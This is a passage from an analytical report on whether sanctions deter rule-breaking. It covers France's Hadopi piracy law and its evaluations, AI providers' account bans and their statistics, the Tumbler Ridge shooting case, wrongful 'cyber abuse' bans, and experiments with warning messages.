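"Beginner-friendly" in that last remark is a euphemism in Bandura's sense. It makes leaving out details sound like a favour to the listener, but the speaker had left them out for fear that the company would restrict what they were doing. One interviewee to whom colleagues sometimes reported had "turned a blind eye" to AI use and expected to keep doing so if people used it responsibly. An employee with a manager like that can reasonably conclude that responsible use is allowed despite the written ban.

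Other interviewees had a reason that is harder to dismiss. One tried not to use AI but felt there was sometimes no choice, because finding a chat message during a meeting meant pressing a series of buttons while everyone waited. On a questionnaire, this person would probably agree that it is all right to break a policy when "you have little other choice", and a researcher would record a defence of necessity. Training staff to reject that excuse would not make the message any easier to find.

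## Does the threat of punishment reduce piracy?

In the meta-analysis by Lowry and colleagues, people who expected punishment pirated only slightly less than others. But most surveys on this question compare people who face the same penalties, and it would be a better test to study what happens when a country introduces a new one. France did so in 2009 with a law that is the best-known example of a graduated response, a scheme that warns people first and punishes only repeated violations.

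### Two warnings, then a prosecutor

The law and the agency it created are both called Hadopi. The regulator Arcom took over the agency's work in 2022. Internet subscribers in France have a duty to make sure that nobody uses their connection for piracy, so the regulator can act against them without proving who downloaded a file. The scheme covers only peer-to-peer networks, in which users copy files directly from each other's computers.

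Rights holders report the internet addresses of people who share their works, and the agency asks the internet provider for the subscriber's name. Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy*, a summary of a ruling by France's highest administrative court, describes what happens next:

1. The subscriber gets a first warning, which explains the duty and the possible penalties.
2. If the agency learns of another violation within six months, it can send a second warning by registered letter.
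3. If there is a further violation within a year of the second warning, the agency tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible and can refer the case to a prosecutor.

A private subscriber who ignores the warnings risks a fine of up to €1,500, according to Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025). If investigators identify the actual pirate, that person could face up to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Judges could originally also suspend a subscriber's internet access, but the government abolished that penalty in July 2013.

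Very few people were penalized. Figures published by the French National Assembly show 2,640,490 first warnings and 270,673 second warnings by the end of January 2014, with 959 cases at the third stage. In *Une évaluation des effets de l'Hadopi via les perceptions et comportements*, Darmon and Pénard count only 400 referrals to prosecutors by September 2015, so most of those 959 cases probably never reached one. Of the 56 referrals whose outcome the agency knew, about 30 led to convictions, with fines of €50 to €1,000, and most of the rest ended with a formal reminder of the law.

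TorrentFreak (2017), a news site about file sharing, reported nine million warnings and 189 convictions after seven years, about one conviction for every 48,000 warnings. By 2020, the fines totaled €87,000, while the agency had received €82 million in public money (TorrentFreak, 2020). Courts have since handled more cases, and Arcom learned of 999 case outcomes in 2024, nearly half of them financial penalties.

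On 30 April 2026, the Conseil d'État restricted the third step. It ruled that Arcom may not link a subscriber's identity to pirated works a third time without permission from a court or an independent authority, because the titles could reveal private matters. Until the government changes the rules, Arcom can make that link only to send the first two warnings. In September, Musset (2026) reported in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice* that four associations had gone back to court because the government still had not complied.

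### Did the warned pirates stop?

Arcom says that 75% of the subscribers it warns at each stage do not reoffend. Hadopi's *Bilan d'activité 2019* reported more cautiously that the agency had *detected* no further violation by 70% of subscribers after a first warning.

That difference matters because the agency misses most piracy. Techdirt (2020) noted that rights holders referred nine million cases to the agency in 2019 alone, yet it had sent only 12.7 million warnings since 2010. If someone who keeps pirating has a one in four chance of getting a second warning, 75% of warned pirates will seem to have stopped even if none of them did. To tell whether warnings work, the agency would need to compare warned pirates with similar pirates it had chosen not to warn.

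Other evidence, from Arcom's 2025 survey, is more encouraging. Among people who had received a warning, 65% said they had cut their illegal consumption, and 57% said they had turned to legal services. They were describing their own behavior in a survey about the authority that had warned them, so some may have exaggerated.

The number of people using peer-to-peer networks also fell, from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. But much of this drop may be displacement, in which people switch to another method of breaking the rules instead of stopping. By 2025, 80% of people who consumed content illegally used streaming or direct downloads, which the warnings don't cover, and only 18% used peer-to-peer. Faster connections would have made streaming more attractive even without the law. About a quarter of French internet users still consume culture or sport illegally, a share that Satellifacts'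 *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026) describes as fairly stable.

### Two evaluations

The two main studies of the law's effect reached opposite conclusions. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) looked at what people bought, while *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) surveyed people about their piracy.

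| | Danaher and colleagues | Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Weekly iTunes sales | Survey answers about downloading and the chance of detection |
| Sample | France and five other European countries, July 2008 to May 2011 | 2,000 French internet users, May 2012 |
| Comparison | France with the other countries, before and after March 2009 | People who thought detection likely with people who thought it unlikely |
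| Data and funding | The four major record labels supplied the data. IFPI, the industry's trade body, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. | Brittany's regional council and Marsouin, a research network, paid for the research. |
| Result | Sales 22 to 25% higher than expected | No substantial deterrent effect |

The Senate backed the law in October 2008 with little publicity, and French iTunes sales continued to follow the same trend as sales in the other countries. In March 2009, the law came before the National Assembly and Google searches for "Hadopi" jumped. French sales then rose relative to sales in the other countries and stayed higher. The agency sent its first warning in September 2010 and had punished nobody by the end of the study. So if the law caused the rise, it did so through publicity and the threat of punishment, before anyone was warned or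 fined.

Danaher and colleagues also checked whether sales rose more for music that people often pirate. They estimated a rise of 30% for rap and hip-hop, but only 7% for a group that included classical music and jazz. This pattern would fit pirates having started to buy music, but the genre data came from only two labels, and none of the genre estimates was statistically significant on the researchers' strictest test. Another change specific to France, such as a surge in smartphone ownership among young people, could have produced the same pattern. Downloads made up only about a fifth of French music sales in 2011, so even a 22% rise in download sales would have added only a few per cent to the total.

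Respondents to Arnold and colleagues' survey put the chance of detection at 36% on average. That was too high by most measures, since only about one in six peer-to-peer users had ever received a warning. Of the whole sample, 22% used peer-to-peer networks. In the simplest analysis, someone whose estimate of the chance of detection was ten percentage points higher was about one percentage point less likely to use them.

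But, as with students who cheat using AI, getting away with piracy may itself make people think the risk of detection is low. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that some people wrongly thought the agency also monitored files shared on USB sticks. These people gave higher estimates of the risk, but their mistake gave them no other obvious reason to avoid peer-to-peer. After the correction, the link between expected detection and piracy was no longer statistically significant.

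Arnold and colleagues concluded that the law did not deter people, but their results don't support so firm a claim. Their corrected estimate showed a larger reduction in use than the simple one, about five points for every ten-point increase in expected risk. But it was very imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 points less use to one point more. Their own test also found no clear sign that the correction was needed.

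Three of the four researchers later softened the conclusion. Darmon, Dejean and Pénard (2016), in *La réponse graduée de l'Hadopi a-t-elle eu des effets sur le piratage*, separated music from films in survey data from French internet users and found a deterrent effect for music. Darmon and Pénard's slides, which use the May 2012 survey, show that people who expected detection used peer-to-peer less for music. For films, the link with peer-to-peer use was not significant, but people who expected detection used paid services more.

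### How both could be right

The sales study measured France's first reaction to the law, and the survey took place three years later, after people had had time to notice that almost nobody paid a fine. The sales study also compared France with Germany, whereas the survey compared French people with each other. If the publicity of 2009 frightened everyone in France equally, only the comparison with Germany could reveal the effect.

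People can also buy more music without pirating less. Arnold and colleagues think sales rose because the debate taught people about legal sources. Danaher and colleagues accept that their method can't separate the effect of education from that of the threat of punishment. The agency's education campaign probably doesn't explain the rise, which began before the law took effect, but news coverage could have had the same influence.

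A study of French cinemas by Bellégo and de Nijs suggests that the law worked at least partly and temporarily, mainly benefiting American films, which people pirated most. Overall, the French evidence suggests a modest effect that was strongest when the threat was new. It is much less clear whether the millions of warnings had any further effect.

Arnold and colleagues found no sign in the sample as a whole that people got around the law by replacing peer-to-peer file sharing with unmonitored downloads, but they did find this among people with many friends who pirated. Those friends may have passed on safer methods. In Morris and Higgins's study, friends seemed to matter partly because they might pass on excuses.

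### Why better detection can backfire

In the simple deterrence model, people weigh a gain against the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty, so doubling the chance deters exactly as much as doubling the penalty. In Arnold and colleagues' model, the two effects differ because a graduated response spreads detection and punishment over time.

Their model has one warning, which costs nothing, and a fine *F* the second time the agency detects the person, who then gives up peer-to-peer for good. They say that adding more warnings makes no real difference. Let *g* be what a person gains each month from peer-to-peer compared with the alternatives, *p* the monthly chance of detection as they see it, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. After a warning, carrying on is worth

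(*g* − *p* × *F*) / (*r* + *p*).

The person stops if *p* × *F* is greater than *g*, much as in the simple model. Before the warning, someone who plans to stop when it arrives has no fine to fear, so piracy is worth

*g* / (*r* + *p*).

This is positive however large *p* is, so anyone who would enjoy peer-to-peer starts using it, even if a warning is almost certain. The chance of detection only affects how heavily they use it.

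The risk of detection can both discourage and encourage downloading here. Heavy use brings the warning sooner, which is a reason to hold back. But if the warning is coming soon anyway, the person has less future enjoyment to protect and may as well download a lot now.

Suppose a person values light use at €10 a month and heavy use at €15, discounts the future by 1% a month, and faces a €600 fine, which is enough to make them stop after a warning. The table shows what piracy is worth to them before the warning at different levels of detection.

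| Monthly chance of a warning | Light use | Heavy use | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for light use, 4% for heavy | 10 / 0.03 = €333 | 15 / 0.05 = €300 | Light |
| Five points higher for both (7% and 9%) | 10 / 0.08 = €125 | 15 / 0.10 = €150 | Heavy |
| 3.5 times higher for both (7% and 14%) | 10 / 0.08 = €125 | 15 / 0.15 = €100 | Light |

In the second row, better detection has turned a light user into a heavy one, because light use no longer keeps the person safe for long enough to justify giving up heavier use. In the third row, heavy use has become much riskier than light use, so light use is still the better choice.

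The 2014 version of the model assumes that people's sense of the risk rises as in the third row, and it predicts that better detection reduces piracy. *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2019) concludes that better detection can also increase piracy. The second row shows one way this could happen. The heavy user in that row pirates more each month but may pirate less in total, because they get a warning after about 11 months on average, instead of 50, and then stop.

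A heavier fine has no such side effect. Someone who has already been warned faces a larger expected fine for each further month of piracy. Someone who hasn't been warned yet, but would keep pirating after a warning, has more reason to delay that warning because it brings the fine one step closer. At the original 2% and 4% risks, the same person would choose as follows.

| Fine | Before the warning | After the warning |
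|---|---|---|
| €50 | Heavy use | Light use |
| €150 | Light use | Light use |
| €600 | Light use | None |

Arnold and colleagues therefore concluded in 2019 that a heavier punishment is the only measure that unambiguously deters piracy. Their conclusion comes from a model, and it depends on people believing they will be fined. In France, the maximum fine was already €1,500, but a pirate who had read that there was one conviction for every 48,000 warnings could reasonably have ignored it, and doubling the fine would have made little difference.

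### Lawsuits in America and a new law in Sweden

From 2003, the American record industry sued individual file sharers without warning them first, and it publicized the lawsuits. Danaher and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Sudip Bhattacharjee and others, which found that these legal threats significantly reduced the amount of pirated music on offer, although plenty remained. According to Arnold and colleagues, the same study found a much stronger effect on people who shared many files than on those who shared few. This may be because heavy sharers expected the industry to sue them first.

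Some of the fear soon wore off. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, then rose to 18% by February 2004. Some of that rise probably came from legal downloads, since paid download shops were growing. Some of the earlier fall may have come from people who kept downloading but no longer admitted it.

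Sweden offers the clearest evidence on how long the effect of a threat lasts. In April 2009, a new law made it easier for rights holders to find out who was behind an internet address. In a 2014 article, the economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and estimated that the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. After that, the effects almost disappeared, probably because of weak enforcement, they thought.

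In France, the rise in iTunes sales lasted for the two years that Danaher and colleagues could observe. The gap seemed to narrow towards the end, but they couldn't tell whether this was more than chance.

These cases suggest that a new law can frighten people until they learn how small the risk is. Darmon and Pénard's survey fits this explanation. People who understood Hadopi well put the chance of detection at 20%, compared with 38% among those who didn't. However, this difference may be because experienced pirates took more interest in the rules.

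### Providers that warn before they ban

An AI provider that always warns users before banning them also lets the first violation go unpunished. If users know this, better detection will mostly produce more warnings, and some users may try everything they are curious about before they get one. The warning needs to make a later penalty believable, and the provider needs to impose that penalty often enough for users to hear about it.

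However, several of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI providers, and some of the differences help providers. French law required the agency to monitor people at random, so it could not single out those it had already warned. An AI provider can monitor warned accounts more closely, which raises the chance of a ban when the user is deciding whether to continue. Users who expect this closer monitoring also have a reason to avoid the first warning.

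A provider also doesn't have to promise a fixed number of strikes. Anthropic's enforcement clause, for example, allows it to suspend an account for any violation, so users can't be sure that a first violation will go unpunished. A provider can also refuse to produce the forbidden output, which removes the gain from breaking the rule, whereas the French agency couldn't take back a film that someone had already pirated.

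Other differences make the threat weaker. In the model, the second detection ends the person's use of peer-to-peer. A banned AI user may be able to open a new account or move to a rival service, in which case the ban is little more than an inconvenience. A user with years of saved work in the account would lose far more. The severity of a ban therefore varies widely between users, whereas a €600 fine is the same amount for everyone.

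The model also leaves out guilt. A pirate who cares only about money treats a warning as information about the risk. But a student who has told herself that nobody minds piracy may find that harder to believe once her provider has written to object. The first strike could then make her feel guilty about continuing, even though it carries no penalty.

Finally, the model treats piracy as a habit that builds up over months, so a scheme can do some good even if it doesn't stop the first few downloads. That approach doesn't work for requests for weapons instructions or a sexual image of a classmate, where one successful request can do the harm before any warning arrives.

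## Do account bans reduce AI misuse?

AI providers ban millions of accounts, but the figures they publish don't show whether this reduces misuse. Bans could deter people who are afraid of losing their accounts, or they could incapacitate banned users, which means taking away their means of breaking the rules whether they are afraid or not. Both effects are weaker if a banned person can easily open another account or switch to another tool, and banning someone who did nothing wrong prevents no misuse.

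### From a flagged prompt to an appeal

Detection is mostly automatic. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", which are versions of Claude set up to recognize particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor a conversation as it happens. Anthropic also compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image, called a hash, with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools, along with user reports and staff reviews.

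The response to a violation depends on how serious it is and whether the user has a record. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said it would terminate an account for violations as serious as uploading child sexual abuse material. For lesser violations, an automated system kept a history of each account and warned users that they could lose it. Users who continued could lose access to one service or all of them. Trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations before OpenAI terminated an account, and a person also handled any appeal. Under its current rules, OpenAI "may" tell users the details and reasons.

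This ladder resembles the French Hadopi scheme, but the violation history is tied to an account. A banned person who opens a new account starts again with a clean record unless the provider recognizes them.

### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic has published ban figures for four half-year periods, in updates from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column divides reversals by appeals in the same period, so that rate is approximate.

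| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have grown, but Anthropic may also have gained users, improved its detection or caught people who open accounts in bulk. The count may also include more kinds of violation than before. Anthropic's first two updates described bans as enforcement of its usage policy, while the later ones also mention its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have belonged to people whose only violation was using Claude from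 an unsupported country.

The number of bans depends on both how many people break the rules and how many of them the provider catches. Suppose 100,000 people break the rules one year and the provider bans 10% of them, or 10,000. The next year, fear of a ban halves the number of violators to 50,000, but better detection lets the provider ban 40% of them, or 20,000. Bans have doubled even though misuse has fallen by half. Bans can also fall without any drop in misuse if offenders learn to hide. And a single spammer with ten accounts can add ten bans to the total.

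A new detection tool can raise the number of reported violations, as Anthropic's child-safety figures show. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 2,018 came from a classifier that recognizes images missing from the databases of known material. In August 2025, Anthropic had mentioned only checking images against known ones. The classifier would have increased the number of reports in 2026 even if users had uploaded the same material as before.

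OpenAI provides even less information. Its *Trust & transparency* page has no total for banned accounts. It lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number, but ChatGPT also has far more users. OpenAI's separate enforcement data for the European Union are easy to misread. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company files warnings under suspensions of service, and one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. A count of suspensions would therefore include people who never lost access.

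Neither company's transparency page reports what people did after a ban, and, as with Hadopi's warnings, measuring deterrence would require a comparison group.

Anthropic's finances suggest that a good deal of rule-breaking continued while bans were at their highest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported an estimate, from the filing for the company's stock market listing, that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of them may only have broken regional restrictions, and Anthropic may have banned others after they had paid. But the estimate still shows that strict enforcement costs a provider money, and Anthropic warned investors that enforcement could slow its growth.

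### Few reversals, unknown errors

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about one ban for every 270 it imposed, or 0.4%. This figure leaves out wrongly banned people who never appeal, so it doesn't measure the error rate. They may think an appeal is hopeless or find it quicker to open another account.

Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them by mistake. If 100 of the wrongly banned people appeal and reviewers recognize 40 of those mistakes, the provider will report 40 reversals, or 0.4% of bans, even though 10% were mistakes.

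The true error rate could also be very low. If most of the banned accounts belonged to spammers who knew why they were banned, few would have had grounds to appeal. A provider may also reverse a deserved ban to give someone a second chance. The share of successful appeals roughly tripled in 2026, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it acknowledged a larger share of them.

Independent reviewers could help settle this, but they need to see what the user did. Appeals Centre settles disputes between users and online platforms, mainly social media, in the European Union. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content needed for an independent review.

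### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a resident of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to a later lawsuit, the system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then looked at the case, and OpenAI banned the account. Staff also considered telling the police, as the company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). They decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent planning, OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

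On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Bond (2026) reports these details in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, based on what the authorities have said.

OpenAI then discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, so the ban had not kept her off the service. It already had a system for recognizing banned users who came back, but it found this account only after her name became public.

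The public record doesn't show whether the second account made any difference to the attack. OpenAI refused to give the shooter's chat history to the provincial government, which was suing the company (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI was also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). It's also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings, since the authorities had already dealt with her several times and had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act.

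Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over its decision not to alert the police. Their lawsuits allege that its investigators recommended doing so and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February that the company had made its criteria for referrals more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems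 use.

In April, OpenAI described its approach to violent users in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). According to The AI Brief's summary of that post, OpenAI may now extend a ban to a user's other accounts and may try to stop the person from opening new ones. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reported that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI also planned to give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence.

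The emphasis on referrals makes sense, because the threat of losing a chatbot account is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to die. A ban also doesn't protect anyone if the user returns under another name, and the provider may then know less than before because it can't tell that the new conversations are from the person it banned. But leaving the account open to monitor it would mean continuing to serve someone who may be planning a murder. The referral figure has the same weakness as the ban figures, since it doesn't show how many of the 200 people were dangerous or how many dangerous people OpenAI missed.

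Even if a ban deters nobody, a potential victim may still want one. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an account locked until at least 6 May. The account's owner had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, and she expected him to use it again to plan threats against her. A lock might at least slow him down, but that would again depend largely on whether OpenAI recognized him if he came back.

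### What happens when a forum closes

A platform can also act against the places where people learn to break the rules. In December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where more than 229,000 users had gathered to find ways around AI safeguards. The notice on the page cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. PiunikaWeb reported that former members were already filling Discord servers (online chat groups) and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms. Some users clearly moved elsewhere, but nobody counted how many did and how many lost interest.

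Research on earlier closures suggests that many users don't follow a banned community to a new site. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. More of the forums' users than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The study covered only Reddit, though, so the people who left may have been just as hateful elsewhere.

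In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. They were r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who resent their lack of sexual relationships. After the move, both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization than before.

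If jailbreakers behave in the same way, closing a forum will mainly affect casual users. Someone who would have copied a prompt from Reddit may not bother to look for a private chat group. The most committed members will probably move elsewhere and may become more hostile to AI companies. Similarly, the makers of sexual deepfakes came to distrust mainstream platforms after Reddit banned their forum.

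Hateful posts do less harm when fewer people see them, so shrinking a hateful community usually helps. But a jailbreak can do as much harm in a group of 500 people as in one of 229,000, if one of the 500 uses it to produce something dangerous. A smaller group may also keep its methods secret for longer, which makes it harder for a provider to find and fix the weaknesses they exploit.

### Why an accurate detector flags so many innocent people

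When violators are rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a provider has a million users, and 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules. If its detector catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 9,500 violators and 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent users. Just over half of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong.

The table shows how this changes with other invented figures. The detector catches 95% of violators in every row.

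| Situation | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users are violators, 1% false alarms | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| Only 0.1% of users are violators, 1% false alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% of users are violators, 0.1% false alarms | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| As in the first row, but staff then clear 90% of the innocent people and, by mistake, 5% of the violators | 9,025 | 990 | 10% |

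Human review helps a great deal in the last row, but staff must examine 19,400 cases. A provider can save money by banning people automatically, but it will then ban more people by mistake. It could also send warnings automatically and have staff review only the bans, since a mistaken warning harms the user much less than a mistaken ban.

In practice, false alarm rates also differ between groups of users. A detector built to catch hackers will rarely flag someone who asks for recipes, but it may often flag people who test computer security for a living. The rate could average 1% across all users and still be 20% or 30% for those testers.

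Wrongful bans also weaken deterrence. In the simple model, a violation costs a person *p* × *S*, the chance of a ban times the value of the account. But if people who follow the rules also face some chance *q* of a ban, breaking them adds only the difference:

(*p* − *q*) × *S*.

Suppose an account is worth $500 to its owner, who expects a 10% chance of losing it for a violation. If obeying the rules carries no risk of a ban, the violation has an expected cost of $50, and an owner who would gain $40 from it holds back. If the owner thinks that even obedient users have a 4% chance of a ban, the violation adds only $30 to the expected loss, and the owner goes ahead. For most users, the chance of a ban despite obeying the rules is probably tiny. But to a security researcher who has watched colleagues lose their accounts over permitted work, it may seem nearly as large as the chance of a ban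 for breaking the rules, in which case the threat of a ban gives the researcher very little reason to obey them.

### The "cyber abuse" bans

A dispute over reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions) gave such researchers reason to worry in autumn 2026. People had started using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex to reverse engineer the software in their own devices, for example to remove advertising from a smart TV or revive a gadget that its manufacturer had abandoned. Users then began to report refusals, warnings and bans (Koebler, 2026, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*). Most of what follows is the users' own account, which outsiders can't check against the companies' logs.

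The best-known case involves a security researcher who posts as log4j. On 23 October, OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "cyber abuse", two days after log4j published work on a 2025 Samsung television. The account held about $500 in credit. Log4j insisted that the work involved only the researcher's own device and had never included malicious hacking. On 3 November, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologized, restored access and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. These details come from *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which noted that the email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

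Meanwhile, Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, had written on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. He blamed the difficulty of drawing the boundary between permitted and prohibited use. That is plausible, because people with legitimate and malicious aims can ask the same question, but it was little help to people who had lost their accounts despite obeying the rules.

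Koebler went further, arguing that AI companies protect other large companies, and that they copied the whole internet to build their models but object when customers use those models to take control of their own devices. This is a clear case of condemning the condemners, but it isn't an excuse in Sykes and Matza's sense, because if Gogineni is right, the customers broke no rule. Still, wrongful bans make the same complaint more convincing when it comes from real violators. Someone who did use Codex to attack another person's network can now point to log4j and say that OpenAI bans people for nothing.

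Some affected users told others they were moving to models from other sources. Koebler expects the practice to shift to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, where no provider can monitor or ban them. The provider would then be unable to monitor the legitimate users who left, as well as any violators among them. It would also lose customers who had done nothing wrong.

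Technical faults also cause wrongful bans. OpenAI admitted on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) dates the issue to 5 June 2026 and shows that it lasted less than three hours. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that people who lost their accounts through a bug were having their appeals denied without explanation. A reply confirmed that an error had deactivated some accounts and asked anyone still locked out to contact support. If rvarella was right, these appeals failed even though OpenAI was clearly at fault, which is another reason not to treat the number of reversed bans as the number of mistaken ones.

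### Does it help to explain a ban?

The most relevant research on explanations is about Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes say why. For the 2019 article *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 people a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

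In another article from the same year, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver and two colleagues looked at behaviour, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. People who had received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from automated tools, which is encouraging for AI providers that deal with millions of accounts. But moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so mainly for people who seemed willing to learn, which could partly account for the better behaviour.

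The results also concern removed posts, and someone who loses a post can follow the rule in their next one. A banned AI user can apply the lesson only if the provider lets them back in, or if they open a new account, which the provider would probably close if it noticed. Explanations are therefore likely to help more with a warning or a temporary suspension than with a permanent ban.

Explanations would help most with people who didn't know they were breaking a rule, such as the manager who let Claude rank job applicants. A fraudster could use the same explanation to avoid detection. A provider can limit this danger by naming the rule and the conversation that broke it, without revealing which words or patterns it detected.

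## Do warnings at the moment of the act work?

A warning can also reach people while they are deciding whether to break a rule. In the strongest experiment, a warning about the law cut the share of people who tried to enter a dubious website from 60% to about 40%. Other studies compared one warning with another, or only asked people what they planned to do, and their results are more mixed. Nearly all of this research is about illegal sexual images or piracy rather than AI.

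### A fake website in Australia

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, tested warnings on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From August 2019 to March 2020, the researchers ran a men's fitness website that carried an advertisement for a fake pornography site. The fake site offered free access to anyone who uploaded their own sexual picture of a woman. Of about 29,000 visitors to the fitness site, 528 clicked on the advertisement, and a computer randomly assigned them to three groups.

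The control group went straight to the fake site's front page. Everyone else first saw a full-screen warning, "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18", with a link to Australia's online safety regulator. For some, the warning came with a nine-second cartoon in which a man uploads a picture and police arrest him.

| Group | People | Clicked "enter" on the fake site |
|---|---|---|
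| No warning | 102 | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 76 (43%) |
| Text warning with cartoon | 249 | 94 (38%) |

Both warnings had a statistically significant effect, but the difference between them could easily be chance, so the cartoon may have added nothing.

About half of the people who saw a warning went no further, but some of them would have left without one. Many people in the control group, who saw no warning, also left at the front page. Among those who clicked past a warning and reached that page, 79% clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the control group who reached it. The warnings therefore seem to have stopped mainly people who were only half interested.

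The control group also had one page fewer to get through, so some people in the other groups may have left because of the interruption, regardless of the text on the page. A fourth group with a neutral page would have shown how much the wording mattered.

The group sizes are also a concern. If everyone had the same chance of landing in each group, a split as uneven as 102, 177 and 249 would almost never occur. Prichard and colleagues attribute the split to their randomization method, which doesn't guarantee equal groups, but that alone is unlikely to explain it. They also removed repeat visitors and automated traffic, which could have biased the result if it removed more people from one group than another.

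Clicking "enter" only produced a maintenance notice, so nobody knows how many people would have uploaded a picture. Some who clicked were probably just curious about the pornography. The researchers also could not follow people who left, some of whom may have found a real site of the same kind.

An earlier experiment by the same team supports this result. The researchers advertised "barely legal" pornography on the same fitness site, and 73% of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 50% of those who saw a warning about police monitoring or the law.

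### Counting warnings on Pornhub

From February 2021, people in Britain who searched Pornhub for terms linked to child sexual abuse saw a warning that directed them to a confidential helpline. In March 2022, the site added a chatbot called reThink, which gave prewritten answers and pointed people to the same helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results up to August 2023.

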